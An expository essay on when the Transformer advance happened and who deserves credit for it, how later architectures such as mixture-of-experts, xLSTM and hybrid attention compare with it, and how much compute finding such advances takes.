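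## When did the advance happen, and who gets the credit?

Researchers worked out most of the ideas behind the Transformer before 2017, and took several more years to learn what the design could do at large scale. There are at least five candidate dates for the advance:

| Date | Event | Reason to date the advance from it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio add attention to a recurrent translator | The decoder no longer depends on one fixed-size summary of the sentence |
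| 2016 | Cheng and colleagues use attention within one text, and Parikh and colleagues use it without recurrence | Both halves of the Transformer's central idea are in print |
| June 2017 | Eight researchers publish the Transformer | The complete design beats the best translators |
| 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 and Google releases BERT | One pretrained Transformer adapts to many tasks |
| 2019 to 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-2, its scaling laws and GPT-3 | The design keeps improving over many powers of ten in compute |

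### Attention before the Transformer

The first LSTM translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size state. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, let the decoder look back at every source word instead. They posted their paper on 1 September 2014, according to Papernotes' *Bahdanau Attention*, and computed the attention weights as

αᵢⱼ = softmax(vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ))

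Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state before it writes word i, hⱼ is the encoder's vector for source word j, and v, W and U are learned. The softmax runs over all the source words. This form of attention differs from the Transformer's mainly in scoring each word with a small neural network instead of a dot product. But recurrent networks still produced both s and h, one word at a time.

In January 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used self-attention (attention within a single text) to give an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, access to its own earlier states. Later that year, Ankur Parikh and three colleagues dropped the recurrent network. Their model used attention to match words between two sentences, then passed the matches through small feed-forward networks to predict whether one sentence followed from the other. According to the Wikipedia article *Transformer (machine learning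 model)*, this indicated that attention could improve quality without sequential processing. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on that model, soon proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention more generally.

Vaswani and colleagues therefore made the fairly narrow claim that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another using only self-attention, with no recurrence or convolution. Parikh's model classified pairs of sentences and did not generate text.

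### How the date changes the jump

Hernandez and Brown's translation figures show how much the measured gain in efficiency depends on the starting point. Between the LSTM translator of 2014 and June 2017, the compute needed for a given score fell 61-fold measured against an ensemble, or at least 12-fold against a single model. Over those 33 months, it therefore halved every six to nine months. The halving time for language models is about eight months, so progress in translation looks fast but not exceptional.

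Measured from GNMT, which Google described in September 2016 and which already used attention, the gain was ninefold in nine months. That is a halving time of under three months, and it looks like a jump. (Dividing 61 by 9 doesn't give the gain from attention alone, because Hernandez and Brown measured the two factors at different translation scores.)

The evidence from language modelling is different again. Taken alone, the 2018 comparison by Peters and colleagues shows faster software but no jump in quality.

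Dating the advance from 2020 makes it much larger and also more gradual. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that an LSTM would need about 60 times as much compute to match a 2017-style Transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly the compute used to train the 2017 base model. For the same design at GPT-3's budget of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, the implied factor is about 4,000. That larger figure illustrates why the advance is hard to date, but it is a weak measure of the gain because it extrapolates to three million times the compute of the biggest LSTM in the experiments.

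An improvement of this kind is hard to recognise at first because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it may look modest until someone uses it with enough compute. The 2017 paper ends with plans to handle images, audio and video, to restrict attention for very long inputs and to make generation less sequential. Those plans did not include pretraining on huge collections of unlabelled text. Credit for the advance as people know it from ChatGPT therefore goes partly to the people who decided to make Transformers thousands of times larger.

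### Inherited parts and new ones

Much of the 2017 design came from earlier work, most of it recent:

| Inherited part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Recurrent translators, 2014 |
| Attention from decoder to encoder | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
| Dropout | Srivastava and colleagues, 2014 |
| Adam training algorithm | Kingma and Ba, 2014 |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues, 2015 |
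| Label smoothing | Szegedy and colleagues, 2015 |
| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 |
| Shared vectors for tokens at input and output | Press and Wolf, 2016 |

"Attention Is All You Need" also divided attention scores by √d, ran several attention heads in parallel, added position vectors made of sine and cosine waves, and used a particular learning-rate schedule. Its largest change was the arrangement, a stack of layers that alternate self-attention with feed-forward networks.

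Vaswani and colleagues varied the base model to see which choices mattered. These scores are for English to German on a development set, so they differ from the final test scores:

| Change to the base model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| Queries and keys of length 16 instead of 64 | 5.16 | 25.1 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 4.92 | 25.7 |
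| Feed-forward width of 1,024 instead of 2,048 | 5.12 | 25.4 |
| Two layers instead of six | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| No dropout | 5.77 | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 4.67 | 25.3 |

Removing dropout, a technique then three years old, hurt performance more than cutting the number of attention heads from eight to one. Label smoothing raised the translation score but worsened perplexity, so whether a part helps or hurts can depend on the measure.

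"Attention Is All You Need" doesn't test the Transformer without residual connections, layer normalisation or the division by √d, or with recurrence put back in, so it can't show how much of the lead over GNMT came from dropping recurrence. The first good evidence came a year later, when Chen and colleagues gave a recurrent translator many of the same methods and it did about as well as the Transformer.

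### Eight names in random order

A footnote on the first page of the 2017 paper says that all eight contributed equally and that the order of their names is random. It also says who did what:

- Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began testing the idea.
- Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models.
- Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and the wave-based position vectors.
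- Niki Parmar built, tuned and evaluated a very large number of variants.
- Llion Jones wrote the initial code, tried further variants and worked on fast generation and visualisations.
- Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built a new software library, tensor2tensor, which replaced Jones's code.

According to the footnote, the new library greatly improved the results and massively sped up the research. Crediting only the ideas would leave out this work.

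Seven of the eight (all but Parmar) discussed the work on stage at NVIDIA's developer conference in 2024. Jones recalled that they had begun removing parts of the model, expecting worse results, and were surprised when the results improved. By this account, the title *Attention Is All You Need* came from realising that attention was the most important component. None of the removals in the published table improves the BLEU score, so Jones was probably describing earlier experiments that the team didn't publish.

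The paper's footnote gives all the contributors equal credit, but public credit has been less equal. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) describes today's chatbots as Shazeer's invention and reports that the US National Academy of Engineering elected Shazeer in early 2026 for the Transformer work. Shazeer proposed several of the new parts, but Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence, the change that allowed training on long texts to run in parallel.

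Andrej Karpathy has expressed surprise that the 2017 paper is about 100 times as prominent as the Montreal team's 2014 paper, according to Turing Post. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher quoted on the website btbytes, credits the Montreal paper with inventing modern AI and calls Transformers "just an extension". That seems too strong, given the Transformer's ninefold gain over GNMT, which also used attention.

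### Schmidhuber's fast weights

The oldest claim belongs to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM. In March 1991 Schmidhuber described a fast weight programmer, which consists of two networks. The slow network has ordinary learned weights. It reads each input and computes changes to the weights of the fast network, which then act as a short-term memory. In one version, the slow network turns input xᵢ into two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, and updates the fast weights W:

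Wᵢ = σ(Wᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ ⊗ bᵢ)

yᵢ = Wᵢxᵢ

The outer product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to make a matrix, σ is an activation function, and yᵢ is the output.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how close this is to attention. Remove the softmax, and the output for token i is the sum of the earlier values v, each multiplied by the dot product of its key k with the query q. The order of multiplication can then change:

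yᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · qᵢ) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)qᵢ = Wᵢqᵢ, with Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ

This is the 1991 update, with a as the value and b as the key, if σ leaves its input unchanged. The 1991 network also differed in that it applied W to the input itself instead of to a separate query.

We can check this with the earlier example, "Maria lost her". Without the softmax, the scores for "her" are 4, 2 and 2, and the output is 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (6, 4). The fast weight programmer adds up three outer products as it reads, which gives a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying this matrix by the query (2, 1) also gives (6, 4). In practice, linear Transformers divide the output by the sum of the scores, here 8, which gives (0.75, 0.5), compared with (0.84, 0.33) for softmax attention.

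The softmax affects more than the exact numbers. The matrix W stays the same size however long the text is, while a standard Transformer stores every key and value. Schlag and colleagues point out that retrieval from W is free of interference only if the keys are orthogonal (their dot products are zero). If each key has d entries, at most d keys can be orthogonal to one another. In the example, d is 2 and there are three tokens. The keys of "Maria" and "her" point in the same direction, so any query that retrieves one also retrieves some of the other. Fast weights thus share the LSTM's main weakness, a memory of fixed size.

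They could in principle train as fast as the Transformer. If σ leaves its input unchanged, each step only adds a matrix, and a computer can add many matrices in parallel. With a nonlinear σ, the steps would have to run in sequence again. In 1991, though, no chips existed that would have made this parallelism useful.

Researchers had linked attention to the fast weight programmers of the 1990s before the Transformer appeared. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues with showing that the two are equivalent when attention is not normalised. Schmidhuber had also used the phrase "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993 for a recurrent fast weight programmer.

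Schmidhuber repeated the claim in a June 2026 essay, where he calls the 1991 system the first kind of Transformer. In a newsletter reply in *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier (2026) accepts the mathematical equivalence and thinks the usual citations neglect it. But akmaier says the 2017 team did something different and important by combining scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads, position information, normalisation and a training recipe in a form that suited the hardware and worked on real text.

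Schmidhuber proposes that inventors should get credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it. By this useful rule, he deserves credit for the central operation of the linear Transformer, but not for the Transformer that displaced the LSTM, because that model's attention uses a softmax and keeps the whole text available. The team that built it also did more than popularise an existing design.

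Schmidhuber's history also traces residual connections, one of the parts the Transformer inherited, to earlier work. Sepp Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student, proposed connections with a fixed weight of one in a 1991 thesis, and these became the LSTM's memory cell. Highway Networks, from Schmidhuber's group, applied a gated version to very deep networks in May 2015, seven months before the residual networks that most papers cite.

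### Why gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that the parts don't each contribute a fixed gain, which makes the credit hard to divide. They compared an LSTM with a modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Multiplying the gain from the switch to a 2017-style Transformer by the gains measured separately for four later refinements predicts a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

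The four refinements alone showed the same pattern, with a predicted gain of 3.55 and a measured gain of 1.33. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so on these figures nearly all the overlap is among the refinements, and very little is between them and the switch from the LSTM. The size of the effect is uncertain because the measured gains come from fitted scaling curves, and individual training runs give different results. They give 5.9 instead of 7.9, and 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the refinements alone.

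Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by imagining a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts no longer fit it. Testing each old part in a modern car would therefore exaggerate how much that part has improved.

A hypothetical example with two components shows what this does to credit. Suppose that self-attention alone doubles efficiency, better training methods alone triple it, and both together raise it twelvefold. The credit for each then depends on which came first:

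| Order | Factor credited to self-attention | Factor credited to training methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention first | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Training methods first | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 2.8 | 4.2 | 12 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a component's average contribution over every possible order of adding the components. Because these gains multiply, the average is a geometric mean, which is √(2 × 4) = 2.8 for self-attention and √(6 × 3) = 4.2 for the training methods. On a logarithmic scale, self-attention gets 28% of the credit if it is added first, 56% if it is added second and 42% by the Shapley value.

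The example also reproduces the mismatch in the experiments. Removing self-attention from the finished system reduces the gain by a factor of 4, and removing the training methods reduces it by a factor of 6. The product, 24, is twice the real gain. Multiplying what each adds on its own gives 6, half the real gain. When parts depend on one another, removing one overstates its importance, and testing it alone understates it.

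In Chen and colleagues' translation models, switching to a Transformer encoder added 0.12 points to the recurrent model's French score of 41.00, but added 0.81 points when the decoder was already a Transformer. The encoder's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.47 points. Switching to a Transformer decoder lowered the score by 1.08 points with the recurrent encoder and by 0.39 with the Transformer encoder, so the decoder's Shapley value is −0.74. Differences this small are partly noise, but they show how much a part's contribution can depend on the order in which parts are replaced.

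Shapley values don't settle the historical question. With ten parts, they require results for 1,024 combinations, each properly tuned, and nobody has run that experiment for the Transformer. They also give equal weight to every order of adding the parts, including orders that could never have happened. In the actual order, dropping recurrence from a full translation model came after nearly all the inherited parts. If the parts reinforce one another, crediting each part with what it added at the time favors the 2017 team.

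### What if nobody had published it?

One can also judge the 2017 team's contribution by how long the field would have waited for a similar advance without it. Several groups were already trying to remove the sequential bottleneck. DeepMind's ByteNet (October 2016) and Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017) used convolutions. Salesforce's quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN, November 2016) kept a running memory but computed its gates from the input alone, not the previous state. Most of its work could therefore run in parallel, and the remaining sequential steps were simple multiplications and additions.

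The groups overlapped. Kaiser worked on the Extended Neural GPU, another convolutional rival, before joining the Transformer project. Vaswani and colleagues thanked Nal Kalchbrenner, who led the ByteNet work, for comments and inspiration.

ConvS2S, a parallel design that appeared a month before the Transformer, beat Google's recurrent system, GNMT, at translation into German and French. It used less than half of GNMT's estimated training compute for German and slightly more for French.

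A single ConvS2S model still took 2.9 to 6.5 times as much compute to train as a Transformer. On average, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved every 8.4 months. At that pace, closing the gap would take 13 to 23 months. This estimate is rough because the Transformer also scored higher, which makes the true gap larger, and because the average pace includes the Transformer's own contribution.

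Someone might well have found the Transformer itself within that time. Layer normalisation, one of the last of the Transformer's borrowed parts to appear, dates from July 2016, eleven months before the Transformer. Attention without recurrence was also public by then. Chen and colleagues' recurrent translator is weak evidence of what would have happened without the Transformer, because it borrowed several of the Transformer's methods.

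At the event that NVIDIA reported, Shazeer drew an analogy with steam engines and internal combustion. He said the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but "it would just have been a pain".

The rival designs would have solved the problem of speed more completely than the problem of connecting distant words. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, the blog post that announced the design, notes that ByteNet and ConvS2S need more steps to connect words that are further apart. The QRNN still had a fixed-size memory. These limits mattered little in translating a 50-token sentence and probably much more in modelling long documents. A delay of a year or two in 2017 would have done little immediate harm, since few developers were training large models on long texts. If the field had settled on one of the rivals, the loss would have grown as budgets grew and texts got longer, unless someone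 later added self-attention.

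## Has any later architecture matched or replaced it?

Some newer designs match the Transformer's loss for the same training compute, but none has displaced it. The leading open models of 2026 keep most of its structure and mainly change its most computationally demanding part, in which every token attends to all earlier tokens in every layer. What developers have kept and replaced helps show what made the 2017 design work.

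### Most modifications don't carry over

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to the Transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline on the same data and settings (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Most gave no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function in the feed-forward layer, or designs with more parameters or slower training. Several other helpful ones came from the same codebase, which suggests that published gains depend partly on details of the software. When the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, all six who replied confirmed that they were correct, so coding errors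 are an unlikely explanation for the failures.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at 1.2 billion parameters with 19 newer modifications (the paper counts 20, including the baseline). After a correction for the number of tests, only two reliably raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, both by less than one percentage point. One of the two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

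Both studies gave every design the same settings, so a change that works only after tuning could fail their tests. Hyper-connections, which split the residual path into several channels, lowered accuracy by two points in the 2026 tests. Yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on one of its newest models, lists a constrained version among the model's components.

A modification can also help at one size and hurt at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models of about ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the losses for four of these designs. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, LConv uses lightweight convolutions instead of attention, and Performer is an early form of linear attention. The slope measures how fast performance improved with compute, so a higher slope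 is better.

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| LConv | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.25 |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly better than the plain Transformer at the smallest size but clearly worse at the largest, where it also used slightly more compute. Performer gained only 0.07 from base to large, half the Transformer's gain. The plain Transformer had the steepest slope of any design. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so extra compute went only into making models larger, and these slopes are not the exponents of a compute-optimal scaling law.

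### Mixture-of-experts

The most successful modification leaves attention alone and changes the feed-forward layers. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each token uses only a small part of the network:

1. The layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A typical number is 64.
2. A router, which is a small learned matrix, multiplies the token's vector and produces one score per expert.
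3. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores, for example four, and turns their scores into weights.
4. Only those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

Training adds a penalty when the router sends most tokens to the same few experts. Compute depends on the active parameters, meaning those each token uses, so C ≈ 6ND still holds if N counts only these. The total number of parameters can be much larger.

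Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about a factor of two. An early DeepSeek model is roughly consistent with that estimate. With 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters active, it performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, which needed about 2.5 times as much compute per token.

Newer designs seem to do better. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the gain grows as the share of active experts falls and as the compute budget rises. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at a budget of 10²² FLOPs. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model had a slightly lower loss with 7.2 times fewer active parameters.

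This comparison counts only FLOPs. The mixture-of-experts model needs almost three times as much memory for its parameters as the dense one, and the chips running it must exchange tokens, so it reduces time by less than it reduces FLOPs. It is also unsettled whether the scaling exponent changes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which more experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law.

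Mixture-of-experts layers don't depend on the Transformer, either. One of the recurrent translators that it beat in 2017 already had them.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

An LSTM has to process tokens in order because its gates depend on the previous state. Modern recurrent designs compute the gates from the current token alone. Each step then has the form

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the network knows every a and b before it starts. Two consecutive steps merge into one of the same form, because

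h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

For example, four steps with a = 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and b = 4, 1, 1, 3, starting from zero, produce the states 4, 3, 3.4 and 4.7 when computed in sequence. In parallel, one processor merges steps 1 and 2 into the pair (0.25, 3) while another merges steps 3 and 4 into (0.4, 3.5). Merging these two pairs gives (0.1, 0.4 × 3 + 3.5) = (0.1, 4.7), the same final state after two rounds instead of four steps. A second set of rounds computes the intermediate states.

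Three families of models use this trick:

- **Linear attention** replaces the exponential in softmax with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ transforms each query and key separately. The past then fits into a running sum of outer products, as in Schmidhuber's fast weights.
- **State space models** update a state by hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and read out yₜ = Cₜhₜ. In Mamba, the best-known example, these matrices depend on the current token, so the model can choose what to store.
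- **xLSTM**, from a group around the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, adds LSTM-style gates to a matrix memory: Wₜ = fₜWₜ₋₁ + iₜ(vₜ ⊗ kₜ).

These memories are much larger than an LSTM's. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that one head of linear attention with vectors of length d is a recurrent layer with a state of d² + d numbers, or 16,512 when d = 128. A standard attention head of the same size stores 256 numbers for each token, a key and a value, so it needs more memory than the linear head once it has processed 65 tokens.

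Merging steps in pairs would use a chip's matrix circuits poorly, so in practice developers divide the text into chunks. Leaving out the gates, each chunk's output is

mask(QKᵀ)V + QWᵀ

The first term is attention within the chunk, without the softmax. The second term retrieves information from earlier chunks through the memory W, which then becomes W + VᵀK. Both are large matrix multiplications. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 128 sequential updates instead of 8,192.

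### xLSTM against the Transformer

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared this design with a standard dense Transformer in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Each run used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, and the largest used almost a million times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

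For the same compute, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout the range. The fitted exponents, however, were slightly higher for the Transformer:

| Training tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Exponent, xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The xLSTM exponents are 2% to 6% lower than the Transformer's, whereas the plain LSTM's was 28% lower. The two studies fit different formulas, so the comparison is rough. If the difference at 22 tokens per parameter is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain shrinks by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute.

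The compute that attention requires could explain both xLSTM's lead and its slow decline. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTM and Transformer models have nearly the same loss when they are the same size. xLSTM does better for the same total compute because its memory updates take less compute than attention, which leaves more for a larger model. At 8,192 tokens, attention makes up 40% of a Transformer layer's computation for vectors of length 1,024 but only 14% for length 4,096, if the software skips the masked scores. Wider models therefore gain less from reducing attention's computation, unless the texts also get longer.

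The study has some limits. Several of the researchers developed xLSTM and work at NXAI, a company that promotes it, and the shared training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model. The researchers also didn't test the models on downstream tasks.

Even so, the results weaken the case that softmax attention was what made the Transformer scale. xLSTM lacks it but has the rest of the modern Transformer: a deep stack with residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers, all trainable in parallel. These parts are probably not enough alone. When Pöppel and colleagues put an ordinary LSTM into a Transformer's framework in 2024, it predicted text clearly worse after training on the same number of tokens. xLSTM also has a much larger memory, which it searches with queries and keys, so a good deal of its design comes from attention.

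The details of such a memory matter too. Performer also used linear attention and trained in parallel, but it scaled badly in the 2022 tests.

### Recall from long texts

Most tokens are predictable from nearby text, so a model can have a low loss and still fail to retrieve a name or number that appeared 50,000 tokens earlier.

Fixed-size memories are weak at retrieval. A linear attention head with keys of length 128 can store at most 128 values without interference, and gates only help determine which values it loses. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), on Ant Group's Ring-linear models, reports that linear attention performs about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but worse at retrieval. The *Olmo Hybrid* experiments found the same weakness when small recurrent models had to look up an entry in a long list.

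More generally, the 2026 tests by Zhao, Lu and colleagues show that loss can be a misleading measure of attention. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which weights each token independently of the others, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

Full attention in a few layers seems to fix most of the recall problem. The larger Ring-linear model uses softmax attention in one of every eight layers and the smaller in one of every five, with linear attention in the rest. In fitted scaling curves, these hybrids had a lower loss than a pure softmax model for the same training compute. *Every Attention Matters* also cites work in which hybrids were better than pure softmax models at retrieval. Only the softmax layers keep a growing store of keys and values, so using them for one layer in eight cuts that store to about an eighth.

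So exact access to the whole text still appears to be valuable, but a model doesn't need it in every layer.

### What leading open models use

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid that keeps full attention in a minority of its layers. DeepSeek's V4 instead keeps attention in every layer but reduces the compute it needs. According to NVIDIA, V4 does this with two kinds of layer. Compressed sparse attention combines the keys and values of groups of tokens into shorter entries, then attends to only some of those entries. Heavily compressed attention packs many more tokens into each entry.

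According to DeepSeek's figures, reported in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the FLOPs and 10% of the key-value storage of its predecessor, V3.2, at a context of a million tokens. The smaller V4 model needs 10% of the FLOPs and 7% of the storage.

V4.1-Flash, which followed in September 2026, partly returns to the encoder and decoder of 2017. The first 20 of its 40 layers form an encoder with a causal mask, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*. The decoder layers take their keys and values for distant text from the encoder's final output, so most tokens in a prompt don't have to pass through the decoder. This nearly halves the work of processing a long prompt, and the model needs a quarter as much fast chip memory for keys and values as the previous generation. DeepSeek changed the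 training data at the same time, so the model's better benchmark scores don't isolate the gain from the architecture.

Nearly all of these savings are in running the model. In a standard layer whose vectors have length 8,192, attention accounts for about 8% of the computation at 8,192 tokens and about 91% at a million. If attention required no computation, training on texts of 8,192 tokens would take only 8% less computation, while processing a million-token prompt would take about one-eleventh as much. More efficient attention could still help training indirectly, since reinforcement learning makes models generate many long texts.

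### The replacement claims of 2026

To show that a design should replace the Transformer, developers would have to train both with the same compute at several scales. Extra compute can make a worse design look better, and Tay and colleagues showed that a lead at one scale can disappear at another. Such comparisons are feasible for modest changes. Tong (2026), in *Multi-Branch Transformer*, tested four sizes of a design that runs several stacks of layers side by side. According to the fitted curves, a standard Transformer needed up to 1.26 times as much compute to match it. The xLSTM and Ring-linear studies also include such comparisons, at least for loss.

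Three companies made much larger claims in 2026, and none of the results they announced meets this standard.

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, sells models whose sparse attention picks out relevant tokens without comparing every pair. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that this attention uses 64.5 times less compute than dense attention at a million tokens. That figure excludes the rest of the model. In a model with vectors of length 8,192, total compute would fall about tenfold. The company's speed figures support near-linear growth in the compute needed to run its models. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a wait of 10.28 seconds for the first token of an answer to a million-token prompt and 45 seconds for four million. The wait is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas quadratic growth would make it 16 times as long.

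Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief technology officer, has argued that hybrids bring only "a scalar benefit" while a purely subquadratic design brings a scaling-law advantage, according to SoylentNews. But this advantage concerns how computation grows with text length, not how loss falls with training compute. Subquadratic has also conceded that it did not train its model from scratch, as Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* reports. An outside evaluation by the data company Appen confirmed near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens, so the system appears useful even though it provides little evidence about training.

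Pathway, an AI lab, calls its BDH-CQ model "post-Transformer". The model has only 150 million parameters and reasons in its internal memory instead of writing out its steps. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that it solved 29.5% of the puzzles in a public ARC-AGI-1 test set at $0.0007 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, solved 34.2% at $0.008 each. BDH-CQ was much cheaper to run, but this comparison covers only one kind of puzzle.

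Pathway also says that early experiments from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow Transformer-like scaling laws. If that is right, the design improves with scale about as fast as the Transformer, not faster. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), Pathway's paper on an earlier version, did train its models under the same conditions as competing models and found that all of them improved with scale. That version used linear attention, so it belongs to the same broad family as the recurrent designs above.

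Fujitsu's PHOTON groups tokens into blocks and processes the text as a hierarchy. Its best-known figure is a 475-fold gain in efficiency. According to News On Japan's *Fujitsu's PHOTON Takes Aim at the Giants of Generative AI*, the gain is in the amount of text one chip can generate when it runs many sequences at once, in a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

In December 2026, Fujitsu announced a 35-billion-parameter PHOTON model that it had trained from scratch. It averaged 56.5% on 26 benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for Google DeepMind's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, according to Mynavi News' *富士通がAIアーキテクチャ「Fujitsu Kozuchi PHOTON」開発、精度を維持しながら推論性能は約10倍* (2026). Different companies trained the two models, so the gap could come from data or training methods as easily as from the architecture.

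Fujitsu also converted two existing Transformers, with 118 billion and 594 billion parameters, to the PHOTON structure. The converted models kept about the same accuracy and processed texts of about a million tokens 11.4 and 9.3 times as fast. Other companies had already trained both as Transformers, so the conversion made them cheaper to run but saved none of their original training compute.

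## Does finding the next such advance take large amounts of compute?

Finding a design that beats the Transformer may take much less compute than showing that it does, which requires training runs at several scales. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the total for training every model in the 2017 Transformer paper, including variants, at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, all on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat all of that training in a little over a day.

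Most of the Transformer's measured value comes at compute budgets that nobody used in 2017. GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as much compute as all the 2017 experiments combined. At GPT-3's budget, the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain in the thousands, compared with about 60 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Some researchers conclude that only developers with a lot of compute can find advances of this kind, while others conclude that a few chips and a good idea are enough.

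### Why a cheap experiment can miss a good idea

In the earlier example, a new design breaks even with the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and its gain grows as the cube root of compute. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs it needs more than twice as much compute as the old design, so a researcher who tests it only there will drop it. At 10¹⁹ its gain is 2.2, which is easy to mistake for better tuning, since turning off dropout gave one small LSTM an eightfold gain. At 10²⁴ the gain is 100, which is too large to miss. Forethought suggests that large experiments partly make up for a lack of research judgement, because a new method stands out more clearly from a well-tuned baseline at larger scale.

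Sanderson and colleagues call an invention compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, at a baseline compute budget but helps a lot at a larger one, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They sorted seven inventions into these two categories, mostly by published results, and tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

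Each model trained for 50,000 steps on the same web text. The measured gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach that same loss. If the modified model never reached it, the comparison used the modified model's best loss instead.

| Invention | Class | Gain estimated from earlier work | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
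|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 | – | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | dependent | 7 to 11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
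| The last three together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

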